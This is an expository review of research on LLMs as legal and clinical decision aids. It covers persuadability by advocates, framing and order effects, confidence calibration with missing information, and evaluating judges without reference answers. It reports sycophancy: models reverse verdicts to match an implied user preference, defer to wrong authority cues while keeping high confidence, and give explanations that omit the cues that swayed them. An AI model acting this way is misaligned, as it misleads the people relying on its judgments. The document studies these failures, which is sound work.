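The game always began with most or all of the prizes hidden, so it doesn't show whether missing information makes models easier to nudge. If models still favoured a default or a random suggestion when they could see every prize, missing information could not be the reason.

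## Hard legal cases

Appeal judges sometimes reach opposite conclusions on the same case, so split decisions are a good source of contested questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split decisions to test how much a model's verdict depends on who argues each side. Five came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

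GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and decided as a court in the case's country would. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and collected about 24,000 verdicts. The judges were not shown which model had written each argument, so an advocate's identity, unlike an expert label, could influence them only through the text.

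### How persuadable should a judge be?

The right to be heard is worth little if nothing a party says can change the judge's mind. Hearing both sides may also improve the decision, since an advocate can raise a point the judge would have missed. But if a judge always sides with the better advocate, the outcome depends on which lawyers the parties chose, and so often on how much money they have. Suttle and Lillis therefore want a judge who responds to arguments but still reaches an independent view. They don't claim to know the right balance, which they regard as a political question.

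Their metric compares how often two advocates win in front of the same judge. If the advocates win m₁ and m₂ of the n cases they argue against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Each advocate argues either side at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. The score is the stronger advocate's win rate minus one half, so a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.25 and the maximum is 0.5. Averaged over all six pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

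The formula ignores which advocate wins more often, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge who decided by coin toss would score 0.04 on average, and the lowest scores are only about twice that.

A low score can also mean either that the judge has a firm view of its own or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To distinguish the two, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. They presented this argument once in a new prompt and once in a conversation that included the judge's own verdict. The table shows results for seven of the 20 judges.

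| Judge | Average persuadability, both sides argued | Changed verdict after one-sided argument, new prompt | Changed verdict after one-sided argument, own verdict shown | Changed verdict when the two sides swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 0.11 | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
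| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 29% | 88% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.20 | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano appears to be one of the most independent models when the prompt includes arguments for both sides, but it changed its verdict about four times in five when the prompt argued for only one. Its low rate of change in the two-sided test probably reflects an inability to distinguish the better argument. Gemini and GPT-5.1 changed few verdicts in either test, which is consistent with their verdicts being based on their own assessment of the case.

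The Claude models changed far more verdicts when they could see that they had already ruled the other way. A reply that argues against the earlier verdict reveals what the user seems to want, which could outweigh any tendency to defend that verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the result to sycophancy, and point out that a judge who hears two opposing parties has no single user to agree with.

### The order of the arguments

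Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured one position in the order. When the judges decided the cases without arguments, most gave their less common answer much less often than their verdicts changed after a swap. Suttle and Lillis therefore conclude that order matters well beyond ordinary instability.

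That comparison overstates the order effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer 8% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the less common answers are spread across cases. Chance alone could therefore explain its 11%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, two runs would disagree in only 3% to 6% of cases, so its 18% suggests a real order effect.

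Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also consistent on legal cases that had divided senior judges, giving the same answer 97% of the time when it was shown no arguments.

### Legal content or rhetoric?

A legal argument, unlike a cue, gives reasons, so a judge who changes a verdict after reading a good argument may be doing the job well. If two advocates make the same legal points and one wins by writing more persuasively, the difference in outcome is closer to a framing effect. Suttle and Lillis tried three ways of separating content from form.

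First, they gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, this should have helped them catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. Second, they had an advocate argue against itself and gave the summary to only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, but mostly by small margins, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore plays some part, though these tests don't show how large a part.

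The third test compared countries. Judges were less persuadable on Irish cases than on American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20 on American cases, 0.09 on English and Welsh ones, and 0.07 on Irish ones. Models have probably read much more American law than Irish law, so the opposite should have happened if uncertainty made judges easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis take the result as a sign that judges respond to legal substance, which they can assess better when they know the law.

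But each country contributed only five cases, and the differences between countries were significant in 13 of the 40 comparisons. With about 32 Irish trials per pair of advocates, a judge choosing at random would also score 0.07. The advocates may also have known less Irish law, which would have made their arguments more alike in quality. The result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

Some judge models also responded to the number of arguments. All four versions of Qwen3 tended to favour the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Human readers did not provide a reliable benchmark either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, when guessing would have produced agreement on about 90. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither shared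 the models' ranking of GPT-4o as the least persuasive.

### No easy cases for comparison

Suttle and Lillis tested only hard cases, so their experiment shows that advocacy influences verdicts on contested questions, but not whether it has less influence on settled ones. They expect competent judges to find the right answer to an easy question whatever the advocates argue.

Adding unanimous decisions would help, but a unanimous case isn't necessarily easy. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that the share of easy appeals can't be inferred from dissent rates. They instead use the records of 102,721 American civil cases to forecast whether each would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. A case counts as easy if its forecast has low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on one outcome.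 The forecasts were correct for 61% of all cases, and for 95% to 97% of the cases in which they gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%.

Researchers could run the persuasion experiment on cases from both ends of that scale. They would still need to check why the hard cases were hard, because an outcome can be unpredictable even when the law is clear, if important facts have yet to emerge.

### Precedent and sympathy

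Another experiment varied the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges and then to law students. It was based on a real appeal at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he supported. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

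The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants read a precedent (an earlier decision by the same tribunal) holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The other half read one holding that it was necessary, which supported overturning the conviction. The defendant also varied, and was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant Serb who had mocked the tribunal. These details were meant to affect how sympathetic he seemed without bearing on his guilt.

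Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Federal judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
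| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld 93% of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when he was sympathetic. The precedent had no reliable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported conviction and 76% when it supported reversal, while the defendant's character made no significant difference.

GPT-4o therefore followed precedent only in a weak sense. The precedent influenced its decisions, but the model still upheld 38 of 50 convictions when the precedent called for reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it leans toward upholding convictions because most real appeals fail.

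The human results also need caution because the 31 judges were split into four groups, so each percentage rests on about eight people. Sympathy may also be a legitimate consideration, since a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had not intended the crimes. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Similarly, when LLM judges compared dated texts, their explanations often omitted the dates that had influenced their choices.

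### Did a clear precedent settle the question?

Every version of the case included a clear precedent, so the experiment varied which side the precedent favored but not how clear it was. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so participants were free to disagree with them, as the real tribunal had done. Its appeals chamber overturned the original defendant's conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, then held in 2014 that no such proof was necessary.

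GPT-4o's verdicts suggest that a clear precedent doesn't always remove a model's uncertainty. The entropy of the verdicts was 0.14 bits when the precedent supported the conviction and 0.80 bits when it supported reversal, although both precedents answered the legal question directly. The precedent seems to have settled the verdict only when it agreed with the trial court. To test whether clear law makes a model less susceptible to irrelevant details, researchers would need to add versions with no precedent or with conflicting ones.

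Posner and Saran also repeated the experiment 14 times, changing GPT-4o's randomness setting or using six other models. Twelve of the repetitions resembled the students more than the judges, and the two exceptions both used GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both randomness settings and GPT-4.1 did so at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one. Sympathy had an effect mostly when the precedent supported reversal. Verdicts were less uniform in those cases, so this doesn't show that sympathy carried more weight in them.

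These effects appeared only in models that could read the full documents. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, and Posner and Saran suspect that summarising removed the signs of sympathy. This can't be the whole explanation, because those signs were in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

When GPT-4o was instructed to consider sympathy, sympathy still did not affect its decisions, but the precedent no longer did either. When it was asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right, both sympathy and the precedent affected its answers. However, according to Posner and Saran, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

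A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case, in which a court had to decide which state's law governed the damages from a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while human judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. If the law did dictate an answer, the judges' nearly even split shows that experts can disagree even when a legal question has a correct answer. Some split appeals may also have a correct answer that one side has missed.

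Whether GPT-5 was the better judge is a separate question. Posner and Saran argue that resembling students counts against a model, because hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. But students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm. People who want judges to apply the law as written will prefer the models' behaviour, while those who value discretion may prefer the judges'.

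### The same question, repeated and reworded

Models can also change a legal verdict when the prompt stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions from real cases, each with the facts and both parties' arguments. All three models sometimes ruled for different parties when given the same question more than once, even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible.

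Other ways to control a model's randomness may not work either. Posner and Saran gave every run of GPT-4o a seed, a number that is supposed to make its random choices repeatable. When they reran the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. About 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect, given how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction in each version.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. American judges often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a car's navigation system counts as an "accessory". Each dispute was presented in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed that the loss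 was covered, and some asked whether it was *not* covered.

Models gave the same verdict in all nine versions of a dispute in only 9 of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, with at least eight matching verdicts in 68 of the 138 disputes. Every version described the same facts, so the changes in verdict are framing errors.

Many of the errors probably have little to do with the contract's meaning. To answer that a loss was covered, a model sometimes had to disagree with the statement that the loss was not covered, which confuses people too. Four of the nine versions produced 67% of the minority verdicts, and three of those four involved disagreement or negation. But even without these four, the models were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

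Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with an earlier survey in which about 30 people judged each dispute. At best, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered, and they predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. One dispute was over whether a policy covering a sudden flow of water from an internal source applied to a leak from a bathtub full of paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

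The other models were small or medium-sized, and many had only been trained to predict text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the idea that training on huge amounts of text is enough to learn ordinary meaning. Current models may be much more consistent. Repeating the test on current models could also show whether wording changes more verdicts in disputes where people disagree, since the survey measures that disagreement directly.

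### When one verdict hides a dispute

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the process by which people would debate and justify the choice. Making a model more consistent would not meet the paper's objection to this.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main legal example is a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of the word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this assumes that there is one correct answer and that a model can reliably provide it. They question the first assumption, while most critics attack the second. Landscaping might mean improving how a garden looks, maintaining its plants or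 reshaping the land. A judge would normally compare these readings and defend one in a public opinion, which others could criticise or appeal. If a model simply answers yes, its answer looks like a fact about English even though it depends on a choice of values.

In content moderation, too, different models use different implicit definitions of hate speech, so choosing a model can amount to choosing a policy. A detailed definition removes some of this ambiguity, but borderline posts remain. In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible contains passages that might qualify, and a yes or no answer would hide why the case is difficult. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it wouldn't help if every model agreed, because the agreement could make a contested reading look like the only one.

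Supporters of using models reply that the alternatives are worse, because a judge can pick whichever dictionary supports the preferred result or rely on personal intuition. They say a model might approximate how most people read the text and apply that reading more consistently and cheaply. Newsom argued that models learn from sources ranging from novels to online comments, and later described them as one aid among several. Purushothama and colleagues also cite the argument that the method only needs to be harder to misuse than existing ones, not perfect.

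The reply has some merit, because human judges are inconsistent too and a court has to rule for someone. But the nine-version test suggests that, at least with the models tested, a lawyer could choose a favorable prompt as easily as a favorable dictionary. Courts could prevent this by fixing the prompt's wording in advance, but that would make the method more consistent, not more accurate, since three of the 15 models gave the same verdict on every dispute when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

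The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A model could estimate that 60% of readers would call the trampoline landscaping, which would show that readers disagree. But that figure, like the share of readers who find "Cheesehead" offensive, doesn't determine which rule to apply. A judge still has to decide whether an unclear policy should favour the customer, and give reasons.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and suggest ways to make that choice visible. In one moderation system they describe, a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a post, and people review the policy if the verdicts differ. This could catch some disputes, but it would also flag cases where the verdict changed only because of the wording. It would miss disputes on which the model is consistent, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on most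 of the appeals that had divided the courts.

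## Model confidence on clinical questions with missing information

Asking a model the same question in several ways can reveal unstable verdicts, but it requires extra work on every case. It takes less work to have the model state its confidence and send the low-confidence cases to a person. This would also protect against misleading cues if models are unsure about the questions where cues mislead them. Medicine is a good field for testing this because many clinical questions have accepted answers and researchers can delete facts from a case.

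### Measuring confidence

Researchers measure confidence in three main ways. Stated confidence is a number the model writes beside its answer. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter or word it gives as its answer. Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.

The probability a model assigns to its answer token can differ widely from the agreement among its answers across repeated runs. If a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually settles the answer, so the token probability may be close to 100% in every run even though some runs end in B and others in C. Agreement would reveal that split, but not an error the model makes every time. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* therefore describes agreement as a measure of self-confidence.

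Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each difference by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). On the other 40, it states 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

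A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. The model in this example got 71 of 100 answers right, so it would have an ECE of zero if it stated 71% confidence on every question, but those scores would not distinguish the 29 wrong answers from the right ones. Confidence is useful for choosing cases to review only if it tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

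### Warnings that remove no facts

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. For each question, the models chose an answer and stated their confidence in it.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model either no warning or one of three warnings. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. In the second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and scored that as correct.

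| Model | Accuracy, no warning → strongest | Confidence, no warning → strongest | Chose "insufficient information" in second experiment | Confidence in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
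| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

Without a warning, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 4 points. Mistral was right half the time but almost completely confident, which gave it an ECE of 49 points.

Calibrated confidence should have barely changed in response to the warnings, because they left every clinical fact in place and even the strongest one changed accuracy by less than 3 points. A large drop would have looked more like a framing effect than good judgment. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models did not account for the signals of uncertainty, but the real problem is that four of the five models were overconfident before any warning.

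### Removing an answer or removing a fact

The second experiment removed an answer option rather than information about the patient. A case describing typical appendicitis still contains enough information for a diagnosis when appendicitis is removed from the options. The accurate response is then "none of these", which the models could not choose.

Llama's and Mistral's average confidence rose when the correct option was removed, although high confidence in one of the remaining options is an error. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell further. It gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

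Removing a decisive fact from a clinical question should reduce a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. A symptom that is right two times in three points to the first disease, and so does an independent scan that is right 95% of the time. Together they give odds of 2 × 19 = 38 to 1, or 97%. Without the scan, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, so a model that still reports 97% is more confident than the symptom alone justifies. On average, less information justifies less confidence, but deleting an irrelevant fact should change nothing, and deleting one that contradicted the other findings can justify more confidence.

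*MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or medical history, and models' diagnostic accuracy fell. Their confidence would also have to fall to stay calibrated.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions with either the correct option or the description of the patient removed. The questions came from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. With the correct option removed, the models failed to choose "None of the other answers is correct" on 6% to 18% of questions. With the patient description removed, they failed to answer that there was not enough information on 10% to 20%. The prompt told the models that such an option might be the right one, so they may do worse without that hint.

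On MedMCQA, the same models failed to report missing information on 86% to 92% of questions. Afrasyab attributes this to the questions, which are short and mostly still answerable after the deletions. The models were therefore probably right to answer. *When Confidence Fails* also used MedMCQA, so deleting text from its questions would have fixed its test only if someone had checked that each deletion removed a fact needed for the answer.

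### Accuracy and confidence after a misleading cue

An experiment led by Nicholas Dietrich at the University of Toronto tested how misleading prompts affect accuracy in radiology. As RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports, ten models answered 400 exam-style questions with four options each, half of them with images. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America.)

| Prompt | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
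|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the prompts must have steered models toward particular wrong answers on the image questions. Similarly, in the simulated consultations in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, 47% to 81% of older models' errors matched the patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, compared with the third expected by chance.

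The expert-like statement lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.16 on text questions and 2.15 on image questions. Baseline accuracy was closer to 50% on image questions, but this doesn't fully explain their larger drop in accuracy. The result is consistent with models giving cues more weight when they can't work out the answer, but the questions differed in format as well as difficulty, and averages can hide differences between individual questions. Telling models to identify and disregard misleading cues recovered 5.6 points of accuracy on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, much less than they had lost.

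*Evaluating the Impact of Authoritative and Subjective Cues on Large Language Model Reliability* measured both accuracy and confidence on one question about when guidelines recommend the drug aripiprazole. Five models answered correctly every time when the prompt was neutral. Accuracy fell to 45% when the user misremembered the answer, and to 1% when the user attributed a wrong answer to an authority such as a teacher. Stated confidence after the authority cue did not differ significantly from the baseline.

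Neither agreement before the cue nor stated confidence after it would have flagged this question for review. The example shows that a cue can reverse almost every answer without noticeably changing the model's stated confidence, but one question isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### When initial confidence predicts a change

In the experiment on the latitude of cities, Kumaran and colleagues found that initial confidence, measured from token probabilities adjusted to improve calibration, predicted changes of mind well. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer and was told that an adviser disagreed, it usually switched if its confidence was below a threshold and usually kept its answer if it was above. The threshold was 92% for an adviser who was right 60% of the time and 96% for one who was right 70% of the time, when it should have been 60% and 70%. Even when the adviser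 was right only half the time, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

Initial confidence therefore indicated which answers were at risk of changing, but many of those at-risk answers had confidence levels that a reviewer would consider safe. The link between confidence and changed answers was much weaker in Hu and Qu's conformity experiment.

A model's confidence, when measured after its first answer, depends on what else is in the prompt. Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. Showing it that answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although this added no information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence more than was warranted.

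*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that asking a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson also changed its confidence. A hospital that uses a model's confidence to decide which cases to refer would therefore need to ask for it in the same way every time.

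Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether a model's confidence still predicts its errors after a user suggests an answer. They used 3,900 knowledge and reasoning questions, and 800 unfinished conversations whose outcome the model had to forecast, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. Wrong suggestions cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 16 points on the questions and 45 on the forecasts. For Mixtral 8x22B, the drops were 7 and 38 points.

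Sicilia and colleagues suspect that the forecasts were more affected because the outcomes were inherently unpredictable. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers. Correct suggestions raised Mixtral's accuracy by 30 points on the questions and 29 on the forecasts.

Confidence was scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of being correct and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A confidence of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. On this measure, token probabilities explained at most 1.4% of the variation in whether forecasts were correct. Accounting for whether the user had made a suggestion, and how sure the user claimed to be, raised this to between 2% and 7%. The improvement almost vanished when how sure users claimed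 to be did not match how often they were right.

Models also made poor use of users' doubts. A user who is only 20% sure of "yes" on a yes-or-no forecast favours "no". Yet when users suggested a wrong outcome and said they were about 20% sure of it, accuracy fell by 17 to 48 points, depending on the model.

### Sending low-confidence cases to a person

Suppose a clinic sends every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a doctor. The error rates that Tahermazandarani and colleagues report for the original MedMCQA questions imply that this would catch 80% of GPT-5's errors, 17% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Mistral's. With the correct option removed, it would catch 77% of GPT-5's errors, 31% of GPT-4o's and almost none of Mistral's. How well the policy works therefore depends on the model. GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%, so many of its correct answers probably fell below the threshold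 too, and reviewing them might take doctors a lot of time.

Borderline cases have a higher error rate. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, compared their system TrialGPT 2.0 with a consensus of clinicians on 900 pairings of a patient with a trial. The system agreed with the clinicians on 46% of the pairings the clinicians considered possible matches, and on 92% of those they considered clearly good or clearly poor. But most pairings were clear, so the clear pairings accounted for 67 of the 99 disagreements. Referring every possible match for review would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the disagreements.

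Doctors may also follow a model's mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw wrong AI advice before making their own assessment followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it afterwards, they wrongly revised their assessment in 34% of cases. Showing an explanation with the advice roughly halved both rates.

Explanations do not always help, though. In Sicilia and colleagues' experiment, only 1.5% of model explanations mentioned relying on the user's suggestion. People found explanations written after a wrong suggestion about as convincing as those written without one. A reviewer should therefore see the original case, and preferably judge it before seeing the model's answer.

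Asking a question with and without a cue tests the cue's effect more directly than measuring the model's confidence does. If software can remove the cue from the prompt, the clinic can run this test and refer the case when the answers differ. This would have flagged nearly every error that the authority cue caused on the aripiprazole question. It would not flag a question that the model gets wrong both times, and it can't handle cues that are hard to separate from the facts, such as a referral letter that mixes symptoms with a colleague's opinion.

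### Certain answers to contested questions

Referring cases when a model's confidence is low is least useful when competent doctors disagree but the model is consistently confident in one answer. Suppose 60% of surgeons who saw a patient's records would operate and 40% would wait. A model that always recommends the operation with 95% confidence would never trigger a referral, and the patient might not learn that many surgeons would wait. Repeating the question, as MUSE does, would not reveal the disagreement either. This problem may be common, since the models in Temkit's experiment were usually consistent on items labelled ambiguous.

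Measuring calibration doesn't solve the problem, because expected calibration error requires a correct answer for each question. Suppose a model recommends surgery with 95% confidence and 60% of surgeons agree. If researchers treat the majority view as correct, the recommendation is right and 95% is slightly too low. If they compare the model's confidence with the share of surgeons who agree, 95% is 35 points too high. They could instead wait to see whether the patient recovers, but that tests a forecast about one treatment and may not settle which risks were worth taking. The model's calibration is undefined until somebody specifies what the 95% refers to.

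Missing information alone does not cause this difficulty. If a later scan would settle the diagnosis, the model's confidence before the scan should match the share of patients with the same incomplete record who turn out to have the disease.

Doctors can disagree about how a model should respond to an incomplete record. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had two independent clinicians judge a sample of 50 responses. One considered 52% of them suitably cautious and the other 70%, and they agreed on 37 of the 50. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, which may have added to the disagreement. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may also have held different but defensible policies, either asking for the missing facts before advising or giving conditional advice while acknowledging the uncertainty. When all four LLM judges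 approved a response, the stricter clinician still rejected it about a quarter of the time.

Researchers can detect some overconfidence without a correct answer to check against. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had models debate policy and privately rate their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%. If both report 75%, they are overconfident by a total of 50 percentage points.

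Researchers could similarly ask a model in separate conversations how likely it is that operating is better and how likely it is that waiting is better. This would show whether the model favours whichever option the question mentions. But a model could consistently answer 95% and 5% even when surgeons disagree, and researchers would detect this only by comparing its answers with the spread of surgeons' opinions.

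## Evaluating judgments that have no reference answer

When researchers compare models with the spread of human opinion, how they ask people for their opinions can change which model looks best. Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having several people rate each item, treating the majority's rating as the reference answer, and counting how often the judge gives the same one. This works if every item has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where raters could reasonably defend more than one rating for an item.

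### Ten raters who split six to four

Suppose ten people rate the Cheesehead sentence. Six call it harmless and four call it derogatory. A few may have made mistakes, such as misreading the sentence, and would correct them on a second look. Others may have found both answers reasonable and just picked one, because the instructions didn't say whether a word is derogatory when only some readers take offence. The rest may disagree on principle. One thinks the writer's friendly intention decides the matter, another thinks the word's history does, and neither would accept the other's answer after a second look.

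Asking people to check their work would remove some of the mistakes, and a more precise definition would reduce the vagueness. People might still disagree on principle after both changes, although the website could decide which view its policy follows.

A forced-choice question, in which each rater picks one answer, records all of this as a 6–4 split. In a multiple-answer question, raters instead select every answer they consider reasonable. The table shows two groups that give identical forced-choice results.

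| | Flexible group | Firm group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "harmless" | 2 | 6 |
| Accept only "derogatory" | 1 | 4 |
| Accept both | 7 | 0 |
| Choose "harmless" when forced | 6 | 6 |
| Choose "derogatory" when forced | 4 | 4 |

The majority label is "harmless" in both groups. The distribution of forced choices preserves the minority view, but it is also 60% to 40% in both. The groups differ only in their multiple-answer ratings, where eight people in the flexible group accept "derogatory", compared with four in the firm group. If the site removes any post that at least half of raters could reasonably call derogatory, it should remove the sentence based on the flexible group's ratings but keep it based on the firm group's.

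Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with the equation

O = F E θ

where θ gives the share of raters who would select each set of answers after careful thought, E gives the chance that a rater selects a different set by mistake, and F gives the chance of picking each answer from a set when forced. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In the flexible group, four of the seven people who accept both answers pick "harmless". With no mistakes, the share choosing "harmless" is therefore 0.2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.6. In the firm group it is simply 0.6.

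Infinitely many values of θ can produce the same O, so more forced-choice ratings would not reveal which group the site has. Adding an option such as "either answer is reasonable", and telling raters when to use it, would make it possible to identify the group.

### Choosing between judges

Forced choices are most misleading when people and judges differ in how they choose between answers they find acceptable. Suppose the flexible group's majority label is "harmless", and one judge always accepts only that answer. A second judge accepts both answers in seven runs out of ten and only "derogatory" in the other three. When forced to choose one, it usually picks "derogatory". The first judge therefore matches the group's majority label every time, while the second rarely does.

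In the flexible group, 90% accept "harmless" and 80% accept "derogatory". The first judge's rates are 100% and 0%, and the second's are 70% and 100%. Adding the squared differences from the human rates gives an error of 0.65 for the first judge and 0.08 for the second. The first judge is much further from what these people think, even though it has perfect conventional agreement.

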